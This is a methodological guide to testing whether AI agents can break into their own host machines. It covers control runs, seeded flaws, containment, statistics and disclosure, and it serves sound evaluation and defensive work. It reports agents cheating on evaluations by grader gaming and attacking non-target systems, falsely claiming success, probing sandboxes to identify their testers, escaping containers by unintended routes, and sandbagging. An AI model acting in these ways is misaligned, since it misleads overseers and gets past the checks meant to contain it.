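| Control run | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fixed script on the patched machine | Doesn't reach the marker | The set-up gives the account access it shouldn't have |
| Fixed script on the machine with a seeded flaw | Reaches the marker | The seeded flaw doesn't work, or the checker misses successes |
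| Skilled person on the flawed machine, with the agent's tools | Reaches the marker | The task is impossible with those tools |
| Agent on a harmless task of similar length | Completes it | The agent or its harness can't operate the machine |
| Agent that does nothing | Scores zero | The checker rewards inaction |

The script starts with the same rights as the agent. It tries to open the marker directly, then tries to exploit the seeded flaw. Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of automatic solver to prove that a task is possible. Running the same script on both machines also shows that only one of them has the flaw.

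A do-nothing agent has exposed a serious error in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. Some of the tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. The correct response leaves the database as it was, so an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did.

Having a security specialist attempt the same attack with only a screen, mouse and keyboard helps separate the limits of the tools from the limits of the agent. If the specialist can't exploit the planted flaw, the agent's failure to do so is little evidence about the model's ability. One or two volunteers are too few to give a reliable human success rate, but the tester can use their times to set the agent's budget.

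The harmless task should require the same operations as the attack, such as opening a terminal where the harness allows it, writing and running a small program, and copying text from a file. If an agent manages these steps but never reaches the marker, at least the interface didn't cause the failure.

#### Choosing the seeded flaw

The most important control is running the agent on the flawed machine. If the agent succeeds there and the checker detects it, repeated failures on the patched machine are some evidence that the patch stops the agent. If the agent fails on both machines, the experiment provides no evidence about the patched one.

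Two or three known flaws of increasing difficulty are better than one. An agent may easily exploit an obvious set-up error and still lack the skill to exploit any flaw a real machine might contain. If the only flaw is too hard for every current model, the test can't compare them. The tester can use the specialist's times to rank the flaws by difficulty. The results measure skill with those particular flaws, not how common such flaws are on home computers.

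Testers also introduce flaws by accident. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that while researchers were developing the container benchmark, one model found and used an escape route they hadn't intended. The tester should therefore find out how the agent reached the marker in every successful run, on either machine.

In a test of whether an agent can break into the machine, reaching the marker by an unplanned route is a success. It may be more important than success by the planned route, because other machines may have the same hole. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, CAISI tells models that they must use the specified vulnerability and that causing the same outcome any other way is a failure. That rule suits a benchmark of skill at exploiting known flaws.

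### Getting the agent's full ability

A failed run is evidence of inability only if the agent tried, had enough time and had tools that worked. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, which covers 6,390 records of test runs, AISI lists refusals and tool faults among the problems that lower the quality of results. For each unsuccessful run, a tester should record whether the agent refused, gave up early, ran out of budget, crashed the machine, hit a tool fault, or tried and failed.

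A tester should count refusals separately from failed attempts, because treating them as failures makes a capable agent look weak. The prompt should state truthfully that the machine belongs to the tester and that the attack is authorised. AISI can also have a vendor's filters switched off, because vendors trust it as a testing partner. Most testers can't, so their results describe the product with its safeguards in place. That is a legitimate thing to test, but the tester should state it in the hypothesis.

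#### Steps and tokens

An agent's token budget can determine the test result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in one set of hacking exercises only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million. One longer exercise would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

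AISI found that an agent's token use rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens and a one-hour task uses millions. The specialist's time on the flawed machine therefore gives a first estimate of a reasonable token budget. AISI cautions that the variation around this trend is large, so the estimate needs a generous margin.

A better method is to record how many tokens the agent had used when it reached the marker in each successful run, then plot the share of runs that succeeded within each token budget. If the curve is still climbing at the limit, the measured rate is a lower bound. A level curve gives some reason to think that more tokens wouldn't help, at least with this harness.

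Giving all three arrangements the same step limit makes them hard to compare. In arrangement B, a single command may do the work of a dozen clicks, while every click in A and C may also bring a new screenshot that uses tokens. If all three get 200 steps, B gets far more work done. It is fairer to give each arrangement enough steps for its success rate to level off, and to record time and cost.

#### Prompts and harnesses

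A model can also fail because of its harness, as the worm study showed when a small model did well with good tools. The tester should first try several prompts and harnesses on a practice machine with different flaws from the test machine, then use the best combination unchanged in every counted run. Adjusting the prompt after each failure on the test machine would fit the agent to that machine, and the results wouldn't show how well it would do on others.

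Tests with planted text need the same effort on the attacker's side. CAISI concluded from its experiments on agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, that evaluations have to be adaptive, because a determined attacker may still find weaknesses in an agent that withstands known attacks. Testing a new agent only with last year's planted instructions would probably make it look safer than it is.

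### Cheating

Agents sometimes get a high score without doing what the tester wanted to measure. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's records for such cases and divided them into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of the answer, for example by finding a walkthrough online. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring. For example, some agents on CVE-Bench crashed the target server with a crude flood of traffic, and the scoring program counted this as the required outcome.

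CAISI found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of its CVE-Bench records and 0.3% of its Cybench records. These shares are small, but when researchers expect few or no successes, a single false success would change the conclusion.

Attempts are more common. AISI reviewed the records of its hacking exercises and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others.

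AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists attacking a system that wasn't the target, or gaining extra rights on it, as one of the common methods of cheating. In some cases, that system was the one the agent was running on. Nobody had asked for this, so it bears directly on whether agents attack their own machines unprompted. The evidence is limited, though, because the published rates pool every method, including searching the web for answers, and the agents had already been told to hack something.

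#### Rules that the tester enforces

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to state in the prompt exactly the rules they intend to enforce. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench forbade looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. An obedient model could therefore score lower than one that ignored the rule. The new prompt permits downloading the source code but still forbids looking up anything else about the vulnerability, such as published analyses or exploits.

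A prompt for the laptop test might contain four rules. The agent may target only this computer. Any route to the marker on this computer counts. The agent may not contact outside systems or people. Crashing the machine ends the run as a failure. The last rule is optional, but the prompt needs to include it if the scoring depends on it.

#### Reading the records

An agent's own account is poor evidence of whether it followed the rules. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning a model writes as it works is also incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules, while other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

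Someone therefore has to read what the agent did. A person can do this alone for a few dozen runs, but for hundreds, CAISI uses other language models to flag suspicious passages. It starts with models that flag too much, combines the judgments of several models, and gives them the intended solution. People then check the flagged passages.

Reading the test records also reveals differences that don't show up in a success rate. AISI notes in its study of such records that two models with similar scores may differ in how often they do something disruptive or misreport their progress. An owner choosing between two equally skilled agents would want to know which one deletes things while it works.

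### Does the agent know it's a test?

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Hiding the test is difficult. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and told it to find out where it was and why. It identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username. One request to the service that supplied its language models returned more than a thousand model names, which the agent used to reconstruct a history of AISI's research.

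The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Because they had asked it to look, the experiment shows that an agent can find such clues, but not how often one would investigate unprompted.

Removing the clues can leave the environment empty, which is itself a sign of a test. A fresh Windows installation with no documents, no browser history and one folder named "secret" doesn't look like a computer anyone uses. Invented letters, photographs and bookmarks make the machine more plausible. If the agent starts deleting things, the whole-disk comparison can also show which of these files are missing.

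An agent's knowledge that it is being tested matters more for some hypotheses than others. In a test of ability, the prompt has already told the agent to attack, so this knowledge is a problem mainly if the agent holds back. Success on the flawed machine makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the agent could exploit the easy flaw and hide a harder skill. The problem is more serious in a test of what the agent does unasked, because it may be behaving well in response to the test.

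Making the machine realistic and leaving the prompt silent on whether it is simulated is safer than lying in the prompt. A false statement that everything was simulated contributed to the accidental break-ins of 2026.

### Containing the test

The experiment has to remain safe even if the agent breaks the protection being tested. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI describes three kinds of isolation: limiting the agent's tools, its access to the host, and its access to the network. Keyboard and mouse control is part of what is being tested, so the tester has to leave those tools in place and contain the agent by restricting its host and network access.

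The target should be disposable. For arrangements A and B, that usually means a virtual machine, which AISI recommends for high-risk tests. Arrangement C needs a real USB port and video output, so a cheap physical computer is simpler. After each run, the tester wipes the computer's disk and restores it from an image. Wiping the disk doesn't repair altered firmware, so the tester should also set a firmware password and compare the firmware with a saved copy. If the two differ, the tester should stop using that computer for the experiment.

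The harness belongs outside the target wherever possible. AISI's test software runs outside the sandbox and sends each command in, so an agent that takes over the target doesn't automatically control the program that logs and limits its actions. In arrangement A, a small program on the target may still have to produce the clicks, but the logs, budget and stop switch can be kept outside the target.

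Guan and colleagues applied the same principle to their worm. They assumed that the agent controlled everything inside its virtual machine, so they put all the limits on the host or behind it. The network blocked outgoing traffic by default. The agent could install software from a store of previously downloaded packages instead of the internet. A monitoring program checked the containment rules continuously and restored any that stopped working. They took these precautions because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt.

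#### The connection to the model

The "no outside network" rule needs an exception if the harness runs on the target, because most strong models run in their vendors' data centres. The target then needs a route to the model, which the agent could use to get out. AISI's OpenClaw agent learned a lot through such a connection. The tester should send the traffic through a relay on another computer that holds the account key and forwards only requests to the model. If the harness runs outside the target, or the test uses the separate computer of arrangement C, the target needs no connection at all.

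Isolation makes the test somewhat less realistic. Windows Defender gets part of its protection from Microsoft's servers, so a disconnected machine may be easier to attack than a connected one. An agent without web access also can't look up flaws online. CAISI's policy for hacking tests is a compromise that allows package installation and a short list of approved sites. After its July incident, AISI decided to require a specific justification for every grant of internet access. Full isolation is the better choice for a first experiment, because someone running one test on a laptop doesn't have either institute's monitoring.

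#### Credentials and supervision

The target should hold no personal files or real credentials, including signed-in browser sessions, saved passwords and cloud keys. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends keeping secrets away from agents and replacing sandboxes regularly so that secrets don't accumulate. An administrator's password forgotten in a script would also distort the result, because it would give the agent an easy path to the marker and the test would then measure how well the tester had cleared the machine of credentials.

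Somebody should watch the agent while it works and be able to cut the power and the network without relying on the target computer. The unsanctioned acts in AISI's exercise took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed them only when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during the run.

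An agent given an impossible task may look for ways around the rules. In another AISI exercise, a set-up error had made the task impossible. The agent wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's test systems. AISI reports no damage. On a fully patched machine, the task may be impossible by design, so a tester should expect this behaviour and have the containment in place before the first run. The prompt can also state that "no route found" is an acceptable answer, so that the agent can finish without breaking the rules.

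### A worked example

The tester applies the hypothesis about the administrator's file to all three arrangements. To learn whether giving the agent its own account helps, the tester compares two account types, the ordinary account of a household user and a separate one with no access to anybody's files. The tester tries each account type on a fully patched machine and on one that is identical except for a seeded flaw that leads to administrator rights.

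Three arrangements, two accounts and two machine states make 12 combinations, or cells. With 20 runs per cell, the experiment has 240 in total. Every run uses the same model of physical computer, because arrangement C requires a physical machine and mixing real and virtual machines would make the results harder to compare. The tester runs the cells in random order, so that a change in the vendor's service during the experiment doesn't affect only one of them.

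An account with administrator rights would be a poor choice for either type, because the agent in arrangement C could press Yes at the approval prompt and read the marker without defeating any security control.

#### When nothing happens

Suppose the agent never reaches the marker in 20 runs on a patched machine. If its true success rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is

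(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the agent's attack fails in all 20 runs, the tester has fair grounds for rejecting success rates above about 14%, since they would produce 20 straight failures less than one time in twenty, but lower rates remain possible.

| Runs with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 1% |
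| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

The top row is the experiment with the spare laptop. One failure excludes almost nothing.

The six patched cells have 120 runs in total. If none of them succeeds, the 2.5% bound applies to the average rate across the six cells. A single cell could still have a rate of several percent, and the tester couldn't tell which one.

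Refusals weaken the bound because a run in which the agent refuses doesn't test its ability. If the agent refused in 12 of the 20 runs and tried in the other eight, the upper bound on its success rate when it tries rises to 31%.

Low rates matter because an attacker may be able to try again. An agent with a 5% chance per run has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the experiment could easily miss it. Over 50 independent runs, the same agent would succeed at least once with a probability of

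1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%. Restoring the disk image makes the test runs roughly independent, which repeated attempts on someone's own computer are not.

#### When the two machines differ

Suppose that in arrangement B, with the ordinary account, the agent reaches the marker in eight of 20 runs on the flawed machine and none of 20 on the patched one. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the chance of so uneven a split if the machine's state made no difference. There are eight successes among 40 runs. The chance that all eight would fall on the flawed machine is the number of ways to choose eight of its 20 runs, divided by the number of ways to choose eight of all 40:

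125,970 / 76,904,685 ≈ 0.0016

Doubling this to include an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.003. The experiment has six such pairs of cells, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a fluke. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by six, which gives about 0.008, and the p-value is still below that.

The tester can now conclude that the seeded flaw caused the difference in results, that the agent can exploit a flaw of this kind, and that the checker detects success. The success rate on the flawed machine is still imprecise, because eight of 20 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. A small p-value does not lower the upper bound for the patched machine, which is still 14%.

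Twenty runs per cell are too few to rank the arrangements. If the agent succeeded eight times in arrangement B and four times in A, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.30, so a gap that size could easily be chance. A tester who mainly wants to know whether a command line makes an agent more dangerous needs more runs on the flawed machine and can leave out other cells.

Fitting one statistical model to all 240 runs can make better use of the data than separate comparisons. NIST AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how each factor shifts the odds of success while allowing for variation between test items. These models would suit an experiment with several seeded flaws. But with no successes on the patched machines, the basic version of such a model has no finite estimate for the effect of patching, so the exact calculations above are safer.

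One success on a patched machine would show that the agent can attack the computer it runs on, but it would be surprising enough that the tester should check it before accepting it. The tester should read the record of the run, rule out a password left on the machine by mistake or a set-up error, then restore the image and see whether a person or a script can repeat the steps.

#### Where to spend the runs

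If each run lasts two hours, 240 runs take 480 hours, or twelve working weeks for one person watching one machine. Extending every cell to 300 runs would take fifteen times as long. A better plan is to keep 20 runs in most cells and use any extra time to test the patched machine in the arrangement people are most likely to use, where a bound of 14% is least reassuring.

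## How to report a result

Few people who read about a test like the 240-run laptop experiment will see the machine or its records. They have to decide from a few paragraphs whether the agent attacked its own computer or something more ordinary happened.

### What a reader needs

Each item in the table lets the reader check one of the duller explanations.

| What to report | Explanation a reader can then check |
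| :- | :- |
| Model, exact version and the company that served it | The result came from a different or degraded model |
| Harness and its version | A vendor's limit, or the lack of one, decided the outcome |
| All prompts in full, including the system prompt | Somebody ordered the act, or the wording pushed the agent towards it |
| Tools, permissions and standing approvals | The agent had a command line or an approval that the reader assumes it lacked |
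| The account's rights at the start | The agent "gained" rights it already had |
| Operating system build, updates and changed settings | The agent used an old flaw or a set-up error |
| Safeguards on or off | The result holds only for a version the public can't use |
| Number of runs, with failures and refusals | One success stands for hundreds of unreported failures |
| Human help | A person found the weakness or steered the agent to it |
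| How the tester checked success | The success never happened |
| Action logs | The agent got there by a different route from the one described |

Reporting these facts can settle an argument quickly. AISI reported that internet access in its July 2026 runs was deliberate, so readers knew that the agents had not escaped from a sandbox. In the Claude Cowork case, much remains unclear because one message was left out.

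A model's name doesn't fully identify what the tester ran, because companies that serve the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to record the provider, the version of the test code and every setting. It also advises them to record the settings they tried and dropped. A tester who tried 30 prompts and reports 20 runs with the best one has made many more than 20 attempts.

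The tester should also save the whole context as the harness sent it, including error messages, and not only the prompt they typed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions come partly from the task, partly from the harness and partly from the model's provider, so reconstructing what it saw can be difficult. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, cite a benchmark of harmful requests in which error messages contained a folder path with the word "benchmark" in it. The path revealed that the requests were a test, and researchers noticed only later.

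Refusals are also easy to undercount. Dubois and colleagues first searched their logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search found a few refusals but missed other models that had refused in different words, and some that had stopped halfway.

#### The agent's own word

An agent's claim of success, such as "I now have root access", is very weak evidence until somebody has checked the machine. Confessions deserve the same caution. Marchand and colleagues counted how often agents claimed success after failing to escape a container. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 never did, GPT-5.2 did in 30.8% of failures, and DeepSeek-R1 did in 86.7%. DeepSeek-R1 also submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt, and 94 in one attempt. The percentages are rough, since they appear to come from at most 18 records per model, and newer models may be more reliable.

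#### What the logs add

A pass or a fail doesn't show what the agent did. When Marchand and colleagues read the records of successful escapes, they found four routes they hadn't intended, two of which used default login credentials that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. If they had looked only at the success rate, they would have counted those as container escapes.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, a useful log records what the agent received, what it did at each step, and what it submitted, along with the grader's instructions and decision. The grader's records matter because graders make mistakes too, and the paper cites a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16%. Logs also help readers distinguish failures that look identical in a table of scores, such as a coding agent making a small syntax error and one deleting a whole branch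 of the project.

### What the published standards cover

The reporting standards of 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives AI companies a detailed checklist, written with advice from 23 experts, for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty, and a human comparison or a reason for not having one. It also covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. These last two items would improve most reports of self-attacks.

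The checklist is for benchmarks, which are typically sets of questions, so it has no items for account rights, installed updates or permissions. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity. They are probably right about the items on the model and the statistics, but someone would have to write the items on the machine from scratch. The checklist also covers only how well a test is reported, so a poor test can satisfy every item if the tester describes it honestly.

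Other documents stop short of this kind of test:

- The international network's guidance leaves out tests of agents and the interpretation of results, though it says many of its practices carry over to agents.
- CAISI's draft NIST AI 800-2 has a section on analysing and reporting results, but it is voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks.
- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) merges many earlier recommendations into one framework, based on a review that excluded agent testing because the field was too new.
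- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a broader draft on assessing the real-world impact of AI systems. Comments on it closed on 6 October 2026.

For now, a tester can report the items STREAM lists for the model and the statistics, and add a short description of the set-up. Dubois and colleagues give a good template for the description, a table with one row each for the task, the model, the agent, the environment and what the agent was told. The table also needs rows for the account's rights and the state of the computer's updates.

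*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that a developer's narrative doesn't verify anything, and that a standard for agents should be machine-checkable and scored by outsiders. Part of the list could meet these requirements. For example, a program can check a log's format or compare a disk image with a published fingerprint. It is harder for a program to check whether a person helped the agent, so readers will often have to take the tester's word for it.

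### Four sentences and what each requires

Four sentences cover most results. A tester who lacks the evidence for one of them should use a weaker one.

| Wording | Evidence it requires |
| :- | :- |
| "The agent could do what its permissions allowed." | A record of the account's rights and the harness's approvals, and a log of the act |
| "The agent used a set-up error." | The maker's instructions for the correct set-up, a log showing that the agent used the error, and a control run showing that correcting it closes the route |
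| "The agent broke a documented protection." | The maker's written promise, a machine set up as documented, proof of the crossing that doesn't come from the agent, and a repeat by a person or a script |
| "The agent did so without being asked." | The whole context up to the act, with no order for it from the user, the developer, another agent or planted text |

"Without being asked" describes conduct, so it can be added to any of the other three. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because a prompt can push an agent to do something without ordering it. A report on a case like Irregular's backup-server agent should quote the wording that pushed the agent, so readers can judge how strong the push was.

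A tester who deliberately leaves a known flaw unpatched needs to state this when reporting a success, because the maker doesn't promise to protect a machine that is missing an update. An accurate wording is "The agent exploited a known flaw that the tester had left unpatched."

The amount of evidence needed depends on whether the claim is that something can happen or that it happens often. Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough when the aim is to find dangerous acts. The main worry is then that some incidents were missed. So a report that no agent attacked without being asked should explain how the logs were searched, and a report that gives a rate needs data from every run.

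### A report rewritten

Here is an invented news item of a familiar kind:

> **AI hacks its own laptop.** Researchers have found that a leading AI agent took less than an hour to break into the Windows laptop it was running on. The agent had been asked only to set up a printer, but it gained administrator rights and disabled the firewall. "I now have full control of this system," it wrote. The researchers say Windows can't contain today's AI.

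The item doesn't name the model, the harness or the account the agent used. "Seized" implies that the agent defeated a protection, but the administrator rights could have come from an unpatched flaw or a password, or the account may already have had them. "Asked only" is a claim about the whole prompt, which the item doesn't print. The item also doesn't give the number of runs, and its only evidence of success is the agent's announcement. The last sentence makes a claim about Windows in general, but nothing before it identifies a protection that failed.

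Suppose the tester's records fill the gaps. The same result then reads like this:

> **An agent used a saved password to turn off a laptop's firewall in one of ten runs.** Model X (version 2.1, served by its developer) was setting up a printer from an ordinary Windows account. It ran in version 5.3 of the developer's harness, with a command line and permission to run any command. Windows had every update released by 1 September, and the developer's safeguards were on. The prompt, printed below, was to get the printer working and not to give up at the first error. When Windows blocked a driver installation, the agent searched the user's documents, found an administrator's password in a text file and used it to install the driver and turn off the firewall. Nobody had told it to look for passwords or change security settings, and nobody helped it. The tester confirmed the change by inspecting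 the disk after the run. In seven other runs the agent asked for the password, and in two it gave up. A script on the same account could turn off the firewall with the password but not without it, so the test did not reveal a flaw in Windows.

The rewritten version includes both "used a set-up error" and "without being asked". This makes a weaker claim about Windows and a better-supported one about the agent, which looked for a password it had no permission to use. The version leaves out how often agents do this, because one success in ten is consistent with any rate from under 1% to about 45%.

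### Who should hear about it

Microsoft has nothing to repair in the printer result. For less obvious cases, the definition of a vulnerability used to assign CVE numbers is a useful test. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

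Several of the rules apply directly to agents. A well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the settings shouldn't count as a vulnerability, but an insecure default generally should. Physical attacks count only if the product has a feature or a stated policy meant to resist them. So in arrangement C, changing the start-up disk on a computer without a firmware password wouldn't count, but getting past Secure Boot probably would. Evading an inherently imperfect detector doesn't normally count, and that presumably includes planted text that a classifier misses.

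#### The operating system's maker

The tester should report a finding to the operating system's maker if the agent crossed one of the system's own security boundaries on an updated machine set up as documented. Microsoft's servicing criteria list these boundaries for Windows. Before reporting, the tester should reproduce the result without the agent, because the maker's engineers need to know what the flaw is and how to trigger it, and that is hard to work out from a transcript of everything the agent tried.

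#### The agent's maker

If the agent gets past one of the harness's own limits, such as a block on typing into terminals, the tester reports it to the agent's maker. The CVE rules don't allow anyone to refuse a vulnerability a CVE number solely because the product uses AI.

When an agent behaves badly without breaking a limit, the result is harder to classify, because a vendor's security policy may exclude it. OpenClaw's policy, for example, excludes planted text alone. Policies differ in scope, so the tester should read the vendor's current one before sending a report. The developer of Model X would still want to know about the password, even if its security team did not consider the case a vulnerability. In that case, it is more accurate to submit a report on the model's behaviour than a vulnerability report.

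Some findings need to go to both the agent's maker and the maker of a component the agent uses. When a vendor learns of a flaw in a component it uses, and the component's maker assigns CVE numbers, the vendor must notify that maker and let it assign the number first. That wouldn't be enough in a case like Cowork's, because the agent's maker also has something to fix.

#### Nobody

If the agent only used its permissions, or used a mistake the tester made on one machine, the remedy is to correct that machine. A seeded flaw leaves nothing new to fix, because it is either an old flaw that the software's maker already knows about or one the tester built. CVE rules forbid assigning numbers to flaws created for research, and a flaw in a home-made harness that was never publicly available shouldn't get one either.

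The organisation responsible for the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether to assign one. If the flaw isn't public, a tester who disagrees with the organisation's decision can open a dispute.

### Publishing evidence without a method

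Readers could use a complete log of a successful attack to repeat it. Marchand and colleagues dealt with this risk by publishing 18 scenarios based on documented weaknesses with known exploits and keeping a separate test set private. Help Net Security reports that they kept the test set private for "security and evaluation integrity reasons". Evaluation integrity matters because developers could train a model on public tasks, which would raise its score without making it better at escaping.

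A tester with one laptop can do something similar by publishing the design, the success rate, the outcome level and the class of weakness, while leaving out the exploit, the commands and the exact wording of any planted text. If the flaw has no fix yet, even naming the class may reveal too much, because a hint of this kind helped Claude Opus 4.5 in the container tests and could help an attacker's agent too. Until the maker releases a fix, it is safer to publish only that a boundary failed and that the maker has the details.

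Leaving sensitive details out of a report makes its claim harder to check. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. An individual tester may not find an institute willing to do this, but another security researcher could repeat the attack from the full log and publicly confirm the result under their own name.
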